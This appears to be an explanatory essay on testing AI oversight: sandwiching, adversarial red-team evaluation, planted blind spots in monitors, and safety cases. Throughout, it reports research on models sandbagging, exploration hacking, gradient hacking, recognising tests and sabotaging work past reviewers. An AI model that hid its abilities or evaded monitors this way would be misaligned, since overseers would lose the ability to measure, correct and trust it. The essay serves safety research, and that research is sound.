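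Finally, the model may be underperforming on purpose. This is the hardest cause to rule out, because a model that avoids attacking produces the same flat training curve as one that can't.

### Planting a weakness on purpose

Researchers who study image classifiers have faced the same ambiguity for years. An adversarial example is an image that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. People who propose a defence usually attack it themselves and report that the attack failed, but other researchers have later broken most published defences with stronger attacks.

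*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to test the attack. The researchers build a copy of the defended classifier that is certain to have a weakness, then run the original attack on it. If the attack misses the weakness, its failure against the real classifier is poor evidence that the defence works.

To build the copy, they keep the layers that turn an image into a list of features and replace only the last layer, which turns the features into a label. For each test image, they generate some versions that differ from it by clearly less than the attacker's limit, and at least one that differs by exactly the limit. They train the new last layer to put these two groups in different classes. If the layer separates the groups perfectly, every version at the limit is an adversarial example that the attacker is allowed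 to use. Because the rest of the defence is unchanged, whatever hindered the attack on the original should also hinder it on the copy.

The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks also broke the other two. The stronger attacks passed the test. When an evaluation fails the test, it gives little reason to believe that the defence works, though the defence may still be good.

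The planted weakness must also be hard enough to find. Zimmermann and colleagues measure this by trying random changes to the image, about as many as the real attack tries. If random changes often succeed, a weak attack could also pass the test.

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images, and an attack that ignores the detector might still pass the test. The researchers therefore added an inverted test, in which the attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

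### An overseer with a known blind spot

The data-centre company could test its red team in the same way. It would make a copy of its review process that hides one configuration file from both the engineer and the second model. A specialist would write a few changes with a security hole in that file and confirm that the altered process approves them. The red team, unaware of the hidden file, would then run its usual search with its usual budget. If it found no way to get a hole past this review, its failure against the real process would mean little.

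The other two checks also apply here. The company can measure difficulty by counting how many randomly varied changes exploit the blind spot. It can test whether the search responds to the second model by rewarding the red team for changes that the second model flags. A red team that can raise the number of flags as well as lower it is adapting to the second model's behaviour.

One success is weak evidence, so the company should plant several weaknesses of different kinds. If the red team finds 10 out of 10, the company can be 95% confident that it would find at least 74% of weaknesses like those. With 20 out of 20, the figure is 86%. The calculation assumes that each planted weakness is an independent sample from the kind the company worries about. However, planted weaknesses, like planted flaws in code, may be easier to find than real ones.

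The Codenames experiment already worked partly like this. The researchers had planted every flaw in the overseers, and their search over sampled clues turned out to be a stronger attack on the biased overseer than the trained model was.

A misaligned model might exploit the planted blind spot but save a real one to use later. An algorithm that attacks image classifiers wouldn't deliberately hold back, and the company can't remove this difference by planting more weaknesses. Calibration is therefore good at exposing too little training or sparse reward, but much less reliable at exposing deliberate underperformance.

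### Elicitation and sandbagging

Shlegeris and Greenblatt's evaluation depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to do its best even if it would otherwise underperform on purpose (sandbagging). In 2023 they thought developers could probably do this in most important settings. A sandbagging model has to hold back consistently, because each time it slips and does well, training strengthens whatever led to the slip. They made an exception for extremely sparse reward. Suppose the model knows a secret phrase that would signal to other copies of itself that it is time to rebel. Training could reward the model for revealing the phrase, but only if the model says it at least once, and a random string of 20 letters and spaces would match a particular phrase of that length only about once in 4 × 10²⁸ attempts. Avoiding certain behaviour so that training cannot reinforce it is called exploration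 hacking.

Sometimes developers only need to estimate how well the model would do if it tried, without getting it to do that well. They could measure smaller versions of the model and extrapolate. For example, if three versions of increasing size get harmful changes past the engineer in 10%, 20% and 40% of attempts, and the largest version manages only 5%, the company should suspect that the 5% understates what the largest version can do. The estimate is reliable only if the smaller versions tried and the trend continues. Extrapolation would miss an ability that appears suddenly at a certain size.

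Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* was later less confident, describing the difficulty of preventing sandbagging as highly uncertain and dependent on the task. When developers have good demonstrations of a task, training on them should bring the model up to the level of the demonstrations, or as close to it as the model is able to get by imitation. When they have only a reward, the outcome depends on what the model already knows. A model that doesn't know which actions would earn a high reward will find it hard to avoid them all. If it already knows which action would, and that action is very different from what it normally does, it can avoid ever taking it.

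Redwood Research gives the example of a model that plays the red team in a test of sabotage, the same role it has in meta-level adversarial evaluation. Training would probably work on a model that still has to discover the engineer's weaknesses, but a model that already knows of an obscure flaw in the company's software could withhold it. The red team's failure is therefore better evidence about weaknesses the model would have to find by trial and error than about flaws it already knew about.

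### Experiments with hidden abilities

To test elicitation, researchers need models with a hidden ability they can measure. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without using the password.

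A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one area, such as mathematics, often recovered hidden performance in other areas too. But when the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, performance usually stayed well below the level the password could unlock.

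The researchers also tried training with only a reward for correct answers. This recovered most of the ability to write and criticise code if the weak model being imitated sometimes succeeded. It worked less well on mathematics, where the imitated model almost never found a solution, and not at all when the locked model had learned to produce random text. These results support Shlegeris and Greenblatt's position, including the exception they make for behaviour that training never samples. However, the locked models followed a simple rule and had no goal that led them to resist.

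The UK AI Security Institute later turned the problem into a contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team then had to say which models were sandbagging.

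In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and labeling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, with another 80 hours and the ability to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

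Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After the researchers trained each sandbagger on one correct solution from a stronger model, it performed at least as well on that test as it did with the password. But one harmless model also improved by ten percentage points on a science test, so the blue team could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. The blue team missed the second sandbagger, which held back on only one test, because they ran out of time to train it on that test. Training on other tests had helped in the 2024 experiments, but it did not help with this model.

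This is mostly good news for a red team testing an overseer, because the team doesn't need to know whether the model was sandbagging as long as training produces the strongest attack the model is capable of. The team does need demonstrations of the right task. People can write some harmful changes that get past the engineer, which gives the model a starting point, but they can't demonstrate attacks that no person would think of. The results for the selective sandbagger show that training on easier examples may not bring out those attacks.

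### Models that resist reinforcement learning

Neither of these studies tested models that had learned a strategy for resisting training with a reward. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, built such models from Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. One of them wrote working code in ordinary contexts but wrote subtly faulty code when the task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Its code passed about 65% of test cases in ordinary contexts and 20% when the sign was present. The researchers then trained it with a reward for code that passed the tests.

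A version with little preparatory training soon recovered its ability. A more thoroughly trained version kept scoring low in the evaluation context and high elsewhere. In a similar experiment on biology questions, the model improved in ordinary contexts and got worse in the evaluation context, although training rewarded correct answers in both.

The same training improved an unmodified model, the control, on the biology questions, so a fault in the training set-up could not explain the failure. A red team that sees no progress needs a similar control. It can check that its method works on a model that it knows to be willing and able to do the task.

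Demonstrations again succeeded where the reward alone had failed. On the biology questions, ten training steps on good examples raised accuracy in the evaluation context from 80% to 98%. The coding model recovered fully after about 100 steps on selected solutions from a smaller model. Finer-grained rewards also helped. Models were less able to hold back on programming problems with several test cases than on multiple-choice questions, because different attempts passed different cases, which let the algorithm compare them.

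Jang and colleagues trained their models to resist, and used one family of models and one learning algorithm. The models also reasoned openly about their strategy, so an AI monitor could catch them. The experiments show that a model can have an ability even when its training curve is flat, but they don't show how often this would happen in a model that nobody had trained to resist.

A flat curve can also be mistaken for clever resistance. In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues trained two AI debaters that had learned to answer every question wrongly. The debaters were instructed to keep doing so on health questions, which made up about 14% of the training material. They recovered much more slowly on those questions than on others. But in the transcripts they often gave themselves away, and the judge penalised them for it.

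To find the cause, Brown and colleagues checked five things that must happen for training to remove a behaviour. The training must include situations in which the behaviour occurs, the model must at least sometimes act differently, the difference must affect the reward, the algorithm must turn the reward into a change in the model, and the change must carry over to new cases. Only the last step had failed, as what the debaters learned on other questions did not carry over to health questions while the instruction was in place. When the researchers made health questions half of the training material, the debaters improved equally fast on both kinds of question.

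The same checklist can help a red team find the fault in its own search. It also suggests, as a precaution, training the attacking policy mainly in the setting where the company will use the model, since practice elsewhere may not transfer.

### Could a model corrupt the test of its own ability?

A more capable model might also interfere with training by controlling how the learning algorithm changes it. This is called gradient hacking, after the gradients that the algorithm uses to calculate each change. Shlegeris and Greenblatt suggested testing whether models can do this before relying on any evaluation that involves training. One reader asked what would happen if a model used gradient hacking to fail that test.

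Shlegeris and Greenblatt proposed testing easier abilities that a gradient hacker would also need. For example, researchers could ask a model to predict whether training it on a particular example would make some concept easier to read from one of its internal layers. They would measure a set of such abilities throughout training and in smaller versions of the model. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expected at least one of these tests to give a warning before any model could corrupt them all.

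This answer doesn't rule out ordinary sandbagging on the easier tests. But researchers can find the correct answer to each of these questions by running the training and checking the result, so they can train the model on correct answers, the method that worked best in the experiments above. The approach still assumes that models acquire the easier abilities before the harder ones. If a model acquired both between two measurements, the warning would come too late.

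### When the model recognises the test

In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's evaluation, the red team trains the model to misbehave instead of waiting to see whether it will, so they do not hide the test from it. A model that recognises the test and behaves well at first still has to resist this training to keep behaving well. The tasks can also be openly artificial, which makes proxy failures easier to design.

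Recognition can still matter if it leads the model to hold back, as it did in the models that Jang and colleagues trained. They also checked whether 12 frontier models would hold back without such training. The models took a virology test and could read files about their situation. An AI judge classified 23.3% of the trials as exploration hacking when the files described the training process, the reason for the assessment and how the scores would affect the outcome, and 17.9% when the files gave the least information. Many models reasoned about the training but did not act on that reasoning, and the experiment did not test whether the models that held back could have kept doing so through real training. A red team can look for this problem by running its training with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the resulting attacks.

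It matters more if the overseer recognises the test. An engineer who knows a red team is at work will read each change more suspiciously and may catch attacks that would normally succeed. In the sandbagging contest, the blue team knew it was looking for sandbaggers and grew suspicious even of a harmless model that was only a padded copy of its own trusted reference model. The company should therefore mix the red team's changes into the engineer's normal work, in a copy of the system where an approved attack can do no damage.

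## What each test supports in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The company in the data-centre example would need one before relying on its engineer's review, and a test of that review could supply part of the evidence. But the test uses a substitute for the situation that worries the company, so the claim of safety depends on several premises as well as the test result. Researchers can test some of these premises with measurements, but the rest are a matter of judgement.

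### From a good sandwiching result to the real task

A company that cites a sandwiching experiment wants to conclude that the oversight method will produce good work on the real task. The argument goes like this:

1. In the test, overseers without the relevant expertise got good work from the model by using the method. (Measured, by the experts' scores.)
2. The experts' scores are accurate. (Partly measured, by how often experts agree. Judged where they may share a misconception.)
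3. The method produced the good work, and the overseers did not simply rely on what they already knew or defer to the model. (Measured if the experiment includes those baselines, otherwise judged.)
4. The model will behave on the real task as it did in the test. (Judged.)
5. The real task is no harder to oversee than the test task. (Judged.)
6. The company can tolerate the mistakes that remain. (Their frequency in the test is measured, and the harm they would do is judged.)

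Repeating a sandwiching experiment in other fields provides only limited evidence. If non-experts succeed in medicine, law and physics, it is more plausible that the method will work in chemistry. But all these fields have experts who can score the result, and the real task has none, so more such experiments can't show whether that difference matters.

### From a failed attack to an adequate overseer

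After a failed adversarial search, the company wants to conclude that its overseer is locally adequate, or able to recognise any harm that the model causes knowingly. This takes a different set of premises:

1. The red team trained the model to produce proxy failures, and every policy that did serious harm lost the overseer's approval. (Measured.)
2. The ground truth would have exposed a harmful policy that kept the approval. (Measured if the harm leaves a visible trace, such as a deleted file. Partly judged if experts score it.)
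3. The search would probably have found such a policy if the model was capable of it. (Partly measured, by planting weaknesses in a copy of the review process. Judged as far as the model may have held back.)
4. If the model could hide the real harm from the overseer, it could also hide the proxy failure. (Judged.)
5. The company will use the same model, overseer and working conditions as in the test. (The company can check most of this, but has to judge whether the engineer will stay equally attentive.)

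The main advantage of this argument is that it doesn't assume the model will behave well. It does assume that the red team could get the model to behave as badly as it is able to. It also supports a narrower conclusion, that an adequate engineer would notice the harm. The company must still block the change, and it needs other evidence that the engineer lets enough sound code through.

### What a bad result proves

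Local adequacy is a claim about every harmful policy within the model's reach, so one counterexample refutes it, but no number of failed attempts to find one can prove it. In the earlier numerical example, the red team found a policy that scored 87 with the engineer and 35 with the security specialists. If the specialists are right, this policy refutes local adequacy in the test setting, even if the red team was weak and had failed a hundred times before. To conclude that local adequacy also fails for the real harm, the company needs the converse of its premise about proxies: a model able to hide the proxy failure could also hide the real one.

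A successful attack doesn't show that ordinary training would have produced the harmful policy, or that the model wants to do harm. Someone with strong independent reasons to trust the model could reasonably keep using an inadequate overseer, but they could not cite the overseer as protection against that trust being misplaced.

A bad sandwiching result proves that these people, using this method with this model, did not get good work on this task. It refutes a claim that the method always works, but it does not show that the method is useless, because the overseers may have had poor instructions or the model may have been unable to do the task. The result is most informative when the test task is a sample of the real one. If a company pays specialists to examine 200 code changes that one of its engineers has approved, and they find 30 security holes, the company can conclude that its current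 process is failing without a theory of how the result generalises.

| | Sandwiching | Meta-level adversarial evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | The quality of the work that results from using the oversight method | The overseer's ability to notice harm |
| What the experimenters vary | The method, the overseers and the task | The policy, which they train to do harm |
| What a pass means | Ordinary training or use gave good results on the test task | This red team found no harmful policy that kept the overseer's approval |
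| What a failure means | The method did not give good results with these people and this model | At least one harmful policy can keep the overseer's approval |
| What a pass depends on most | The model behaves equally well where no expert can check | The search was strong, and the proxy failure is a good substitute for the real one |
| What the test misses | Harm that the overseer would approve but that the model did not attempt | Changes in the model's own tendencies, and overseers who reject too much good work |

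### The case for keeping both

Shlegeris and Greenblatt think the main advantage of sandwiching is that it can detect improvements from training techniques that don't make the overseer any better at catching lies. Such a technique might make a model more honest by making good behaviour easier to learn, or by making the model more capable. Sandwiching would detect the improvement because the experts would see better work. An adversarial evaluation would miss it because the red team deliberately trains the good behaviour away. In 2023 Shlegeris knew of no such technique that seemed very useful, but thought researchers might develop some as AI became more powerful.

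They also list several disadvantages of sandwiching, the first of which concerns sudden catastrophes. Many proposed safeguards need a procedure that can recognise any catastrophic action the model is able to take. If the procedure is too slow to run on everything the model does, developers would use it to train a faster detector. Sandwiching measures whether the trained model behaves well on average, so it gives little evidence of whether such a procedure would recognise a rare and disastrous action.

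Their other objections concern whether the test results apply in the real setting. Several different policies can earn about the same reward, so a misaligned model that can tell which fields developers can check could give good answers in those fields and worse answers in others. A sandwiching experiment has to take place in a field where someone can check the answers, so this model would pass. The adversarial evaluation prevents this because the red team trains the model to do badly in the test itself.

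Sandwiching also can't use many of the proxy failures that make it possible to test for hidden harm. Ordinary training gives a model no incentive to delete a particular file on a forbidden server, so the file will still be there at the end of the experiment whether or not the engineer would have caught an attack.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt conclude that developers of dangerously powerful models should run adversarial evaluations even if every sandwiching experiment looks good. They would probably use both methods, while allowing for the possibility that the model is sabotaging the sandwiching experiments. The model could also sabotage the adversarial evaluation by sandbagging, but that is harder because it would lose reward by doing so. In a sandwiching experiment, the model is rewarded for good work whatever its motive.

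### How much a clean record proves

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so for small p the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the company can rule out rates above about 1% at that confidence level, but if the model submits 10,000 changes a month, a 1% rate would still mean 100 harmful changes a month.

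Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such evidence, also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. For the company, the equivalent question is how good its ground truth is. If its specialists would recognise only four in five of the harmful changes, 300 clean trials rule out rates above 1.25% rather than 1%.

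Kaur (2026) calculates how many trials different decisions require in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. In one example, a harm rate of 1% is unacceptable, a rate of 0.5% is acceptable, and the two seem equally likely before testing. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer needs 915 trials with no harmful result to justify release. The number rises to 9,204 if both harm rates are a tenth as high, and to 92,097 if they are a hundredth as high. Such tests are therefore practical for common failures but quickly become impractical as failures get rarer.

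Similar trials provide less evidence than independent ones. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the company makes its 300 test changes by writing 25 variants of each of 12 originals, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 trials then provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

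The bound also covers only the kind of work that the trials sampled. As Kaur points out, a model could cause harm only in situations that are common in use but hardly ever occur in the test. A clean test would then put no limit on the rate of harm in use. If a company tests the engineer on website code and then has the model rewrite the password system, it can't apply the 1% figure to the rewrite without a further argument that connects the two kinds of work.

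#### Why the bound doesn't cover an adversarial search

The same formula doesn't work for a red team's training run, because the attempts are not independent samples. Each one comes from a policy that earlier attempts have shaped. If the model made 100,000 attempts to get a harmful change past the engineer and all of them failed, the formula would put the oversight failure rate below 0.003%, but the company wants to know whether some other policy would succeed. Even a thousand independent samples from the finished policy would give an upper bound only on that policy's success rate.

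Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many attempts it contains. A second trial means starting again from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. The value of a failed campaign then depends on two probabilities. Applied to the engineer, q₁ is the chance that a campaign reports a successful attack if the engineer has an exploitable blind spot, and q₀ is the chance that it reports one if the engineer is adequate. The second isn't zero, because the proxy failure may be too easy or the ground truth may be wrong. A failed campaign multiplies the odds of a blind spot by

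(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failed campaign cuts the odds to a ninth. If q₀ is instead 0.85, meaning the red team reports success against nearly every overseer, five failed campaigns cut the odds only to about an eighth. A red team's success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence its failures provide. Kaur adds that an evaluator can estimate q₁ only with a positive control, a case where the weakness is known to exist. An overseer with a planted blind spot could serve as that control.

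Multiplying the factors for several campaigns assumes that the campaigns fail independently. Five runs with different random seeds may all fail because the reward is too sparse or because the model holds back each time. In that case the later runs add almost no evidence, and the red team would learn more by changing its method.

#### A model that changes its behaviour

Past trials support a bound on a model's future behaviour only if the model keeps behaving the same way. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who waits until the evaluator has certified a system before interfering with it. However the evaluator chooses the trials, no finite set of them can distinguish this system from one that nobody will ever attack. Continued monitoring can help. In one of Singh's experiments, a monitor that could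 withdraw the certificate reduced violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities, partly by stopping the system before it had done all the tasks.

A misaligned model that waits for approval poses the same problem. An adversarial evaluation measures whether the engineer would notice the harm once such a model attempts it, so the company doesn't have to predict when the model will change. This protects the company only while the engineer keeps reviewing the work.

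### Testing the actual model or predicting the next one

Shlegeris wants developers to test the actual model in each setting where they use it. He thinks safety researchers have underrated how much their work will change once dangerous models exist. Researchers currently have neither those models nor the settings where developers will use them, so they have to extrapolate a long way. He expects them later to improve their techniques mostly by measuring how the techniques affect the evaluations that safety arguments use.

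Other researchers use today's results to predict how oversight will fare with stronger models. These predictions are sensitive to how much the attacker improves. Under the Elo formula that Engels and colleagues used for this, if an overseer and an attacker are evenly matched and a new model raises the attacker's rating by 100 points, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 36%. If the rating rises by 200 points, the chance falls to 24%. A company that doesn't know how large the rise will be can learn more from testing the new model than from refining the forecast.

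Forecasts can help a laboratory choose which oversight methods to develop, since it can't test them on models that don't exist yet. A forecast that a method will stop working after two more model generations is a reason to look for alternatives now, even if it is too imprecise to justify releasing a model.

Testing the actual model also requires extrapolation. The company has to argue from a proxy failure to the real one, and often from a field with experts to one without. Shlegeris and Greenblatt accept this, but think that local adequacy carries over between settings more reliably than good results in a sandwiching experiment do. Their approach also depends on having a test that still works for the model in question. Bowkis and colleagues write that researchers can currently test alignment techniques reliably only on models weaker than people, and that these techniques may not work beyond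 that level. If a model can defeat elicitation, or no ground truth is available for any similar task, the company can rely only on forecasts and theory.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt have the better argument when developers are deciding whether to deploy a model they can still test. Extrapolating from weaker models adds an uncertain premise that a direct test would make unnecessary.

### A safety case built on debate

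Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how evidence about an overseer could fit into a complete argument. Their hypothetical system is an AI agent, slightly better than people at AI research, that works inside a sealed data centre and sends out reports. The main danger they consider is that it sabotages research, for example by inventing results. Its developers train it through debate to give correct answers and continue the training while they use it. The safety case makes four claims:

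1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during use, because the training continues.
4. So few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Sandwiching would contribute most directly to the claim about wrong answers. That claim requires human judges to make only limited systematic errors, and Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates as evidence of this. In mathematics, for instance, researchers could compare the judges' decisions with known answers. They list three possible weaknesses in this evidence. Judges who do well in mathematics may do badly in fields where nobody can verify the answer. Researchers can look for known biases in those fields but may miss unknown ones. Nobody has established how low the error rate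 has to be.

The sketch also relies on red-teaming to support the claim that the researchers have found all the important ways such debates can reach false conclusions. An adversarial evaluation could provide some of this evidence. The red team would train debaters to win with false answers, and if the debaters succeeded, they would reveal a problem that trial debates between ordinary debaters might not.

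Exploration hacking can undermine the claim about training, just as it can undermine an adversarial evaluation. Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the agent is not passing up large rewards. They don't yet know how to obtain this evidence. One of their ideas is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, the fixed debater was probably not holding back. A red team that could rule out sandbagging in its own search would have solved much of the same problem.

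The last claim is that a small error rate is enough for safety. If the agent takes 1,000 actions before the developers reset the data centre, and 1% of them are wrong, it makes about ten errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses each error in the most harmful way it can, so the argument works only if effective sabotage needs clearly more than ten bad actions. They also propose running several debates about each finished report and accepting it only if it passes all of them. If a false report had a 30% chance of passing one debate, it would pass ten independent debates only about six times in a million. But if it exploited a bias that all the judges share, it might pass every time. An adversarial evaluation could test for this directly by training the agent to write false reports that pass every debate.

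A setting where a single error could be disastrous needs a different argument. Buhl and colleagues say their third and fourth claims would fail there, since developers could not wait for training to correct a mistake. The argument would then depend less on the average error rates that sandwiching measures and more on the worst action the overseer would approve. Even where no single error would be disastrous, they don't think anyone can yet make a strong case using their argument.

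### Hidden errors in automated safety research

The agent in that safety case might try to deceive its developers, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research agents could lead developers to release a dangerous model without any intent to deceive. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people assess whether the next is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. The assessment depends on tasks with no clear standard, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Agents trained on human approval would inherit these flaws.

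Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves a test for scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A person would probably not do this, so a reviewer might not check for it. Some later research may rest on concepts that people can't follow at all. And because agents produce so much, reviewers will have less time for each result.

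People can combine studies wrongly even if each study is sound. Suppose ten studies test a model for signs of scheming, and each would miss a scheming model half the time. If the studies are independent, all ten would miss it about one time in a thousand, so ten clean results would lower a 50% starting probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and none of the studies can detect anything if it is wrong. Then the same results would lower the probability only to about 9%, and you couldn't tell which case applies by examining any single study.

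Both tests could catch some of these errors. A sandwiching experiment on finished research would show how many ordinary mistakes get past reviewers with AI assistance. The contest with hidden errors that Bowkis and colleagues propose would show which kinds of error those reviewers can't find. Both tests suit the misleading file name, because an expert can recognise the problem once someone points it out.

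Testing for errors in combining evidence requires different test material, since the experimenters must know which conclusion the whole collection of evidence supports. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how well agents predict sets of events that depend on one another. A red team could also build one false assumption into ten otherwise careful papers and see whether the reviewers treat the papers as ten independent pieces of evidence. Neither test would catch a mistake that the experts share, because the ground truth would contain it too.

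The same caution applies when a company cites both tests in one safety case. If the same panel of specialists supplied the ground truth for the sandwiching experiment and the adversarial evaluation, one misconception could make both results look good, so passing both is weaker evidence than passing two independent tests.

### Reporting detection rates

Safety cases have sometimes assumed how well human oversight works instead of measuring it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises weak assumptions of this kind in an argument that a model is incapable of scheming. The reviewers also doubted that tests of a model's outward behaviour could alone provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment. They judged the safety case by the standard for deployment decisions, which is stricter than the one for research.

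An earlier safety case by Google DeepMind relied on the assumption that a company's existing oversight would work as well on an AI system as on human employees. No measurement could count against this assumption, because it contained no quantity. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a safety case for a company called RobotCorp that replaces it with a more specific claim. The claim is that the checking process detects at least a specified number of the attempts that a specified kind of adversary would make, with few enough false alarms for the developers to keep working. An adversarial evaluation can show that a claim like this is false.

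*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly track the percentage of sabotage attempts their oversight detects. This is one of 14 metrics for following how far AI takes over AI research and whether oversight keeps up. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate test results in a sealed copy of its working environment, then report the detection rate in total and for each type of task. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as low to moderate, because the company has to build a realistic copy of its own systems and record both the attempts and the detections.

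The metric measures what the oversight can do under test conditions. It doesn't show how often a model would attempt sabotage without instructions, or how carefully people review real work. Chan and colleagues propose separate metrics for these, including the number of real sabotage attempts and the share of AI-written output found to have defects after different levels of review. They also expect companies with good detection rates to be more willing to publish them, and warn that attackers could use detailed breakdowns to learn what the oversight misses.

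A detection rate is meaningful only for a stated attacker. Prompting a model to misbehave takes little effort, but it may produce much cruder sabotage than training the model against the overseer, which Shlegeris and Greenblatt propose. An overseer who catches 50 out of 50 attacks from a prompted model probably catches at least 94% of such attacks, by the 3/n rule, but this estimate doesn't apply to attacks from a trained model. A company that reports a detection rate should therefore say how it produced the attacks and how much it trained the attacking model.

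The safety argument should also report false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 code changes contain sabotage, and the overseer flags 95% of these but also 5% of the other changes. The company would get 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. If its engineers could investigate only 500 alarms, chosen at random, they would find about nine of the 100 sabotaged changes, even though the overseer flagged 95.
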